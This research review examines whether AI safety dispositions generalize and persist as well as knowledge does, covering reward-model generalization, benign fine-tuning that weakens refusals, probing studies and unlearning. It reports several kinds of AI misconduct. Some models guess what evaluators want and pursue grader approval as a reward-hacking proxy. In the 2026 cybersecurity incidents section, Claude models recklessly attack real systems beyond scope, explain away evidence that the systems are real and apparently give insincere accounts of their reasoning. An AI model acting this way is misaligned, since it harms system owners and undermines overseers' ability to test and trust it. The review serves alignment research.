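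Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have kept the weights fixed, but some models treated the instruction as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted to see. One sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. This makes conduct harder to test on new inputs than competence, since whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the model suspects a test.

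### Why variety may not be enough

When a model learns a proxy instead of the intended goal, the usual remedy is to add training cases where the two conflict, such as CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. The toy model in *Physics of RL* is based on the hypothesis that more varied training can instead strengthen the proxy of pleasing the grader, because that proxy adapts to each new environment.

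Suppose each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01, and training lasts for 1,000 updates. If there is only one environment, training multiplies the odds of a trick that works there by about 21,000. If the updates are divided evenly among 100 environments, training multiplies the odds of a trick that works in only one of them by about 1.1. Pleasing the grader works in all 100, so its odds are multiplied by about 21,000 in both cases.

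Where the grader is accurate, reward-seeking and doing the task as intended both work. Training on more varied environments therefore removes tricks that work in only a few of them, but it doesn't favour honest work over reward-seeking. Where the grader makes mistakes, training favours reward-seeking. This is a serious difficulty for the view that broader training would solve the problem, although broader training with accurate grading would at least remove the advantage that reward-seeking gets from the grader's errors.

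### Separate and shared rewards

Razin and colleagues ran a rare controlled test of whether it matters how a network stores learned preferences. They compared pairs of reward models that were identical except that one used a separate linear layer and the other used the log-ratio.

The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that each version ranked correctly, averaged over six language models. Guessing would score 50.

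| Training data | Test data | Separate layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

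A small example shows why the separate layer does better when the wording changes. Suppose a model answers a prompt "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If the internal representations stay fixed, this raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", but doesn't change the scores for "Sure" and "Nope".

Suppose the two scores each move by 1. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "Sure" falls from 0.3 to about 0.19 and "Nope" from 0.1 to about 0.064. Both are multiplied by 0.64, so their log-ratios are equal and the implicit reward is the same for both, even though "Sure" is the better answer. A separate layer can score "Sure" higher if the network represents it much as it represents "Yes". In that case, training adjusts a direction in representation space, which raises the score of every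 answer that lies in that direction.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-word answers and fixed representations. For longer answers, the log-ratio can reverse a preference. In an experiment with four small models, both the separate layer and the log-ratio learned to rank agreement above disagreement perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the answers, the separate layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio ranked only about 2 percent correctly. All the network's weights could change in this experiment, so the problem isn't limited to the proof's simplified setting.

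Separate storage did not always generalize better. After training on chat, the separate layer did worse on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues cannot fully explain why. It did well on reworded answers because it had access to the network's knowledge of what the answers mean. If anything, this supports the idea that a preference generalizes further when it refers to what a system already knows. The tests only measured how well it judged answers, so they do not show that a model would act on the better judgement.

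### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find hidden information on a simulated network and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. They worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, so they could still plan and act in conditions that Anthropic's earlier tests had not covered.

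According to Anthropic, the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of this model, the copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's steps included a clear statement that the system was real.

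In another experiment, Anthropic reran the model from a point just before a harmful decision and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. The dispute requires scoring recognition and conduct separately like this, and here better recognition did not improve conduct. However, the added evidence still left room for doubt. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped using that route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

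Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that having already started made the model more likely to continue. That would be a different failure from a disposition simply not being triggered by an unfamiliar input.

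In these incidents, the model's stated beliefs in context were wrong as well as its conduct, so they don't fit neatly with the idea that knowledge holds while conduct fails. Bushnaq expects capable systems to correct factual errors because such errors interfere with their aims. Here, the belief that everything was simulated didn't interfere with anything the model was trying to do, and it persisted for hours. If the model really held that belief, the case suggests that errors which suit the task may go uncorrected. Anthropic doubts that the model's reports were entirely sincere, because it gave contradictory answers when questioned.

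One possible cause is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation, which resembles learning a proxy goal except that the assumption is about a fact. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so the assumption is usually right in training, but it can be false elsewhere. Anthropic found a few training episodes in which models excused reckless acts by assuming they were in a simulation, though this became less common as training went on. The company did not identify a root cause.

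Better training seems to help. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more environments that reward stopping at legitimate obstacles. Its average score for biased reasoning in new scenarios fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which was trained without these environments, scored 4.1. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake.

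This evidence is observational and cannot establish how often models behave badly while remaining competent. Anthropic studied these runs because something had gone wrong in them. The incidents involved different models with different training, and all took place in exercises that asked for hacking, without the safeguards Anthropic's released models have. Nobody compared the models' competence and conduct across a matched set of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The follow-up experiments are better controlled, but they start from transcripts in which the model was already heading toward misconduct, and other language models graded most of the results.

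### When capabilities fail too

Knowledge can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. One of the other models in Anthropic's assessment spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It then attacked real systems. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued the attack.

The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics are another example. They ranked new mathematical solutions almost perfectly, but were only about as accurate as guessing on chat and code, however they computed the reward. Judging a solution is partly a skill, and that skill barely extended beyond the training data. The underlying language models could handle ordinary chat, so the failure was in what the narrow training had added.

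Højmark and colleagues found a similar problem with facts. In their early experiments, models that had studied the invented documents could answer direct questions about a grader's preferences but often failed to use the information while programming. Recall remained low in some environments even after the researchers changed the training to make the facts more prominent. The models learned these facts late in training and from a limited set of documents, much as they learn safety behavior, and the facts also failed to carry over reliably to new tasks. Many of the facts were implausible, such as company leaders insisting on one kind of quotation mark, so true facts taught the same way might have carried over better.

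## What remains when fine-tuning removes refusals

Fine-tuning experiments test retention rather than generalization, but they are still relevant to the gap. A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before but comply anyway. Only the second case resembles an agent that understands its world and pursues the wrong goal. Benign fine-tuning is a good way to look for this case because nothing in the new data suggests that harmful requests are acceptable.

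### Shallow safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. "Shallow" refers to position in the answer, not to the layers of the network.

They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared aligned models, which have had safety training, with the base models they came from. At the k-th token of each answer, they measured

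D_k = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before token k. The divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the aligned model's probabilities.

Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal is 0.98 for the aligned model and 0.3 for the base model. If we treat all other openings as one alternative, the divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.3) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.7), or about 1.09. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probability of breaking off to refuse might be 0.02 for the aligned model and 0.01 for the base model, which gives a divergence of only about 0.004.

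For Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues found that the aligned and base models diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. The aligned models opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable" in about 96 percent of their answers to harmful requests. When the researchers made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make the opening likely. The aligned models, in turn, often continued to comply if the answer already began that way.

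Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than the opening of a refusal. People who write example answers rarely start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, a base model's tendency to continue an answer consistently weakens the training signal at later tokens, so training changes the early tokens most.

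The shallowness of these dispositions results from common training methods, and developers can change it. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which moved the divergence deeper into the answer and often made the models more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request before it answers. Training changed this model most across the assessment, and the change peaked around the decision to help or refuse. Overwriting that decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the overwrite.

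The loss of refusals after fine-tuning is also weak evidence about knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of refusal fit the idea that some post-training alters behaviour more readily than broad knowledge. It adds that these studies do not show that post-training affects only style or that it always leaves core reasoning unchanged.

### When ordinary data weaken refusals

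*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that benign fine-tuning weakened the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. The effect varied by subject and was among the largest for malware and fraud.

Gentler training settings can prevent much of this damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) used them to reduce the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from about 16 percent to about 5 percent, without making the model less useful. Averaging the weights over the course of training reduced the share to about 3 percent. The choice of training data also mattered. Two general instruction datasets led to unsafe answers in 16 and 18 percent of cases, but a third led to almost none, even with 50,000 examples. These figures come from a rough measure that counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal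 phrase.

How easily fine-tuning removes refusals therefore depends on the training settings and data as well as on the refusals themselves. None of these results shows whether a model that now complies has stopped recognizing harm.

### Probing 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to address this question in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five benign datasets. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, for 120 of the 138 resulting models and trained all the weights for the other 18.

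The choice of data made a large difference. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B refused. It began to list steps after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics word problems instead. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, which complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the models they came from.

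The probes were trained only on the original aligned models and then frozen. A new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model might have found information about harm in a new form that the rest of the network could not use. A frozen probe tests whether that information can still be decoded in the same way as in the original model.

The probes read two positions. One is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed the whole request. The other is a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that begin the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

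The frozen probes, applied at the end of the request, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was at least 0.9987, even though one of the models complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests.

AUROC says little about distance once the two groups barely overlap, so they also used

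d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread of scores

They then divided each fine-tuned model's d′ by its original model's. A ratio of 1 means the separation is unchanged. The table gives medians.

| What the frozen probe reads | Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | End of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness | Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
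| Length of request | End of request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length of request | Just before the answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | End of request | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | Just before the answer | 0.46 | 0.89 |

In the models with weakened refusal, the representations of harmful requests just before the answer had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed in place. The gap between the two averages shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3.

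For example, suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 5. If the harmful mean falls to 5.3 and both standard deviations grow to 1.3, a harmful request still outscores a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time, but about 41 percent of harmful requests now fall below the threshold. In the real models, the original threshold missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at this position, although the probes still ranked the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

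The length probe is a useful control because Cao and colleagues trained it to tell whether a request was longer than the median, which has nothing to do with harm. It also lost accuracy just before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, and the fall to 0.38 is not entirely specific to safety. But the harmfulness probe tracked refusal much more closely. In all eight models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal kept less of the harmfulness separation than every version that still refused. The length probe gave the same ordering in only two models.

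The change was also larger for harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with than for those it refused. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median just before the answer was 0.39 for requests the model complied with and 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95. The original model's scores barely predicted which requests would later get through, so those requests were not simply borderline cases.

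### What the probes can and cannot show

Cao and colleagues stress that a probe can decode information that plays no part in the model's answer. They also make no claim about whether the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals or merely accompanies them.

A probe may also detect the wording of harmful requests rather than the harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that harmfulness probes were over 98 percent accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace, reports an AUROC of about 0.9 from a nearly untrained network, which cannot have learned what harm is. When the test requests were reworded, the AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8.

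If such a probe can work on almost random weights, it is less surprising that one still works well after fine-tuning, since the words of the request are still in the input. Cao and colleagues guard against this explanation in several ways. Their result held when they matched harmful and harmless requests by length. It also held on pairs of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts, though the contrast between the two positions was smaller. But on requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary requests, and fine-tuning somewhat reduced the separation at both positions.

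The study is therefore strong evidence that benign fine-tuning preserves much of the information at the request, but weaker evidence that this information amounts to an understanding of harm.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in a model's internal states for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. These experiments are further evidence that the model uses something like a judgement of harm, at least before fine-tuning. The paper also reports that fine-tuning designed to reverse refusals barely changed that internal judgement.

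### The output-routing account

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain this pattern by proposing that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, safety training teaches the model to route these representations to a refusal, and benign fine-tuning damages the route but leaves the representations largely intact.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary instructions. After 100 examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. In a version trained beforehand on 10,000 extra safety examples, the rate rose from 0 to 59.6 percent. The researchers also selected ordinary examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. With one selection method, these led to fewer harmful answers than random examples did, but more than half of the answers were still harmful. A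 few unusual training examples therefore don't fully explain the increase.

Knowledge held up better than refusal on SciQ, a set of science questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent and Qwen's from 96.1 to 91.4 percent. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. But in their own results, Llama's knowledge held up less well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 percent.

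| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |

After fine-tuning all weights on 5,000 examples, the exam score was close to guessing, so this result doesn't show competence surviving the loss of refusals. With LoRA, the model gave many more harmful answers but lost only a little on the exam. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring the two together, and these results support that because whether knowledge seems to outlast refusal depends on the method and amount of fine-tuning.

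#### Measuring sensitivity

Guo and colleagues next measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated a gradient g, which records how the log-probability of a refusal would change if each weight moved slightly. They combined these gradients into a Fisher matrix:

F = average of g gᵀ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along v. Sharpness here means the largest value of vᵀFv over all such directions.

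For example, suppose a model has two weights and the gradients for two requests are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The average squared rate of change is 4.5 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. The sharpness is 4.5, and the first weight accounts for 90 percent of the total.

They found that the most sensitive direction accounted for 49 percent of the measured total for refusals, versus 27 percent for SciQ answers. Safety training reduced sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, versus 1.2-fold for SciQ answers. They conclude that refusal depends on a few directions near the output, which benign fine-tuning makes fragile again.

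However, weaker refusals may cause part of the sharpening. If a model chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability p, the log-probability of refusing changes at a rate of 1 − p with respect to the score difference between the two options. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the square of this rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, even if nothing else about the network has changed. Safety training makes refusals more probable, so the same effect could explain part of the earlier flattening. The curvature results fit the routing account but are not independent proof of it.

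#### Moving internal states between models

Activation patching is a more direct test. The researchers ran the aligned and the fine-tuned model on the same harmful request, copied the internal state at one layer from one model into the other, and measured the margin between refusing and complying at the first token of the answer. The effect of a patch is

(margin after patching − margin before) / (donor's margin − margin before)

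For example, if the fine-tuned model's margin is −4 and the aligned model's is 6, a patch that raises the margin to 1 has an effect of 0.5.

Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9 percent of the margin, while copying in the other direction made the aligned model's margin negative. Such large effects are expected, because the state after the final layer determines the next token almost directly. The smaller effects of patching earlier layers are more informative, because they suggest that the fine-tuned model's later layers produce compliance even from an earlier state copied from the aligned model.

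Cao and colleagues locate the change earlier in the network. In five of their eight models, the harmfulness signal just before the answer was visibly weaker by the halfway point. They measured something different, but their results make it unlikely that the change is confined to the last layer. In both studies, information about the request survives better than its influence on the answer.

#### Restoring refusals

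Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to 0 percent after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model could plausibly relearn to refuse from so few examples if it still represents most of what it needs. But harmful answers could also be rare because the model refuses too much, which good scores on general knowledge tests would not rule out.

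Making the answer begin with a refusal phrase reduced the rate of harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one fine-tuned Llama model, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the models' safety knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. However, Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in base models with no safety training. The phrase may therefore work because the model learned in pretraining how refusals continue, rather than because anything remains from safety training.

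*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning does not erase safety behaviour. It finds that fine-tuned models keep much the same loss landscape for harmful content, and proposes using this shared structure to restore refusals.

### No separate block of weights for safety

If refusals depended on a separate component, developers could freeze it, as they can freeze the reward model of a model-based agent. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a component in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

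Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the main directions of change, and did the same for models they had trained specifically on safety. These directions amplified the effects of both harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training, whereas directions specific to safety should have affected harmful fine-tuning much more.

They then fine-tuned on a mathematics dataset with harmful examples mixed in. With the full change in weights, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 61 to 73 percent on a mathematics test, and its harmfulness score rose from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they kept only the part of the change that lay along half of the alignment directions, it reached 65 percent and 1.69. Harmfulness and mathematical skill rose together, so filtering with these directions could not remove one and keep the other.

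The weight changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment. One set of harmful prompts sometimes produced internal states more like those from mathematics prompts than those from another set of harmful prompts.

This result is compatible with the finding that probes separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues compare the directions in which states vary most, whereas a probe can use any direction, however small the variation along it. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts both vary between −100 and 100 along one axis, but along another axis harmful prompts always have the value 1 and harmless prompts 0. Their main direction of variation is the same, but a probe can still separate them perfectly using the second axis. The result shows that researchers have not found a set of directions they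 could protect without also restricting ordinary learning, but a model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that knowledge and refusal overlap. In Llama 3 8B, some of the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to false answers also contributed to refusals. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal states to make it more truthful, its accuracy on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions rose from 14.4 to 20.2 percent, but its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 0.8 to 27.9 percent. The intervention was aimed at factual accuracy but also changed a disposition, which would happen less easily if the two were in separate components.

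### How training can drift towards safety

Even if refusals depend on only a few sensitive directions, it is not obvious why unrelated training would affect them. A random change to the model's weights would have almost no component along any small set of directions. If 1,000 directions out of a billion matter, a random step has, on average, only a millionth of its squared length along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance fails because the direction of training changes as the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

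−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is the initial direction, and the second is the bend in the path. Their theory requires three conditions:

1. The skill in question, such as refusing, depends mainly on a few sharply curved directions.
2. The initial fine-tuning gradient almost entirely misses these directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

Suppose the fine-tuning loss is x − xy, where x and y are two weights that start at 0. Training first changes only x. As x becomes negative, the gradient also changes y, and after time t, y is about −t²/2. If the loss on refusals is 50y², it is about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows with the fourth power of training time, so a failure that looks sudden might come from a smooth process.

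They call the damage "structurally inevitable" only when the three conditions hold, and the theorem covers only early training. It also assumes that the original model is perfectly trained for the skill, although the main results hold under weaker assumptions. One of Kim and colleagues' datasets caused almost no harm, so real fine-tuning need not cause this damage.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues found the expected concentration in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, a measure of how much the weight change overlapped with these directions mostly distinguished harmful datasets from benign ones, though it missed one selection of seemingly benign examples. The measure did not work well with LoRA. They did not measure the bending itself, because calculating it required too much compute.

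This is in some tension with Guo and colleagues' finding that safety training makes refusals much less sensitive overall. Sensitivity can be concentrated in a few directions and still be small in absolute terms, but the fourth-power bound is worrying only if the sensitivity in those directions is large enough to matter.

The theorem also applies to any skill that meets the conditions. Springer and colleagues define a skill by the probability a model gives to good responses, and those responses could be correct answers about chemistry. The theory would explain a difference between dispositions and knowledge only if dispositions met the conditions more often. Guo and colleagues' comparison with SciQ is some evidence that they do, but it compares one disposition with one knowledge task.

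### How far the analogy with agents goes

In the gridworld, the agent's dynamics model remained correct while its reward model led it to the red tile. Language models look similar when, after fine-tuning, they still recognize that a request is harmful but no longer refuse it.

Unlike the language models, which stopped refusing after fine-tuning, the gridworld agent failed without any further training. The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, which suggests that the recognition itself generalizes imperfectly, at least as the probes measure it.

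To recognize that a request for help with stealing personal data is harmful, a model has to predict how someone could use the answer, much as a dynamics model would, and judge that this use would be bad, much as a reward model would. This recognition survives fine-tuning, which fits Millidge's view that models learn human values easily but does not show that knowledge of dynamics is especially durable.

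A closer test would probe separately for whether the model predicts an answer's consequences, such as letting someone enter a locked building, and whether it represents those consequences as bad. Researchers could then see which of these representations survives fine-tuning and whether either still influences the answer.

The comparison between knowledge and refusal is also uneven, because probes measure recognition inside the network while tests of refusal measure what the model does. When Guo and colleagues judged knowledge by the model's answers on MMLU, much of it seemed to disappear, though some may have remained inside the network. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often left a capability in place but changed how the model used it. If that happened here, the split is between what a network represents and what it expresses, and it affects knowledge as well as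 dispositions.

Most of this evidence also concerns supervised fine-tuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards maintains safety guardrails. If so, supervised fine-tuning may weaken refusals partly because the model learns to imitate answers that always comply. General instruction datasets consist almost entirely of such answers, which may be why they weakened refusals more often than mathematics or medical questions did in Cao and colleagues' study.

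These experiments also do not compare refusals with facts that a model learned equally late and from equally few examples. Guo and colleagues trained their models on SciQ shortly before the benign fine-tuning, but Llama had already scored 92.6 percent without that training. Its answers relied on knowledge from much earlier, whereas its refusals came largely from post-training.

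## Whether the difference lies in what is learned or in when it is learned

If pretrained knowledge outlasts refusals, that could be because it is knowledge rather than a disposition, or because the model learned it earlier and from far more text. To tell which, researchers also need to know how well models keep facts they learned late and dispositions they learned early.

| | Learned in pretraining | Learned afterwards |
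|---|---|---|
| Facts | Most stay in the weights after training meant to remove them, but models get some wrong after learning similar new facts | Two of three removal methods erased them almost completely. Weak evidence: one small set of invented facts |
| Dispositions | They survive some post-training in multiple-choice tests but make little consistent difference in realistic ones. Weak evidence: few studies, which disagree | Refusals often weaken after benign fine-tuning, although models can usually still tell harmful requests from harmless ones |

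If durability depended on content, facts would be more durable than dispositions, whether they were learned in pretraining or later. If it depended on timing and quantity, both facts and dispositions would be more durable when learned in pretraining.

### Pretrained facts after deliberate removal

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, while keeping the rest. A model that gives wrong answers afterwards may have lost the knowledge, or may still store it without using it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test to distinguish these two cases.

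They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, nobody could work out from the new weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer the model originally learned, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

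Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by splitting the facts. They choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on the correct answers to four-fifths of the questions and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, so if it gets them right again, the information must still have been in the weights. Their measure is

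recovery rate = (unlearned model's test accuracy after retraining) / (original model's test accuracy after the same retraining)

For example, if unlearning cuts a model's accuracy from 80 to 30 percent, and retraining raises it to 72 percent while the original model stays at 80, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90 percent.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to give the facts a low probability, another disrupts its internal states when it reads about them, and the third trains it on wrong answers. On three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method when unlearning did little damage to the model's other abilities. Stronger unlearning also often failed to remove the facts.

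Refusals also come back after a little training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples restored them. This recovery is harder to interpret because a model can learn a general rule from ten refusals and apply it to new harmful requests, whereas it can't work out an eleventh date from ten others. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning.

### Pretrained facts during ordinary fine-tuning

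A language model recalls facts from pretraining less accurately when it learns new facts of a similar kind. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 16,000 short questions, half of which it had reliably answered correctly beforehand and half of which it had never answered correctly. They then tested it on other facts that it had reliably recalled before fine-tuning.

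Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new answers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained it only on answers it already knew, accuracy ended at 96 percent, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

To test whether the model forgets because it runs out of capacity, Kaplan and colleagues taught it which countries a large number of invented places belong to. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real city names, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the city-like names but by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across four increasing levels of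 resemblance to real names. If a lack of capacity were the cause, the losses would have been similar for names and codes.

Their explanation treats the network as a memory that looks up answers by subject. Each subject has an internal representation k. When the model learns a new fact about subject j, the score of a possible answer for an old subject h changes by roughly

change in score = (learning rate × effect on that answer) × (k_j · k_h)

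The last factor measures how much the two representations overlap. Suppose learning that Bergadena is in Greece shifts the model's preference 2 points from Italy towards Greece for a subject with an overlap of 1. The model initially prefers Italy for Milan by 1 point. If Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.71, the shift is 1.42 points and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.45, the shift is 0.9 points and the model still places Milan in Italy. Kaplan and colleagues measured average overlaps with real cities of 0.71 for the city-like names and 0.45 for the codes, but they use the theory only to predict which facts are damaged more, not by how much.

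This account could apply to refusals as well as facts. Harmful requests resemble ordinary ones in many ways, so learning to comply with ordinary requests might weaken refusals through the same kind of interference, but nobody has tested this.

The training method also matters. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, it learned almost all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Penalizing changes in the weights worked much less well. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, because the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

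The experiment closest to benign fine-tuning used 15,000 examples of general instructions. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its level before training. That loss is small compared with the collapse of refusals in some models, although changes in factual accuracy and refusal rate are not directly comparable.

Obscure facts seem easier for a model to lose. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match terms from a catalogue of gene functions with their identifier codes. Before fine-tuning, the model could correctly give only 43 of the 800 codes selected. It got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once over 20 passes through the training data. It lost facts included in the training data at about a tenth of the rate of those left out.

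This supports one prediction that follows from Bushnaq's premises, that fine-tuning will damage rarely used facts as well as refusals. The sample is small, though, and the count includes facts that the model may have got right again later. The codes also look very similar, so interference may have been unusually strong.

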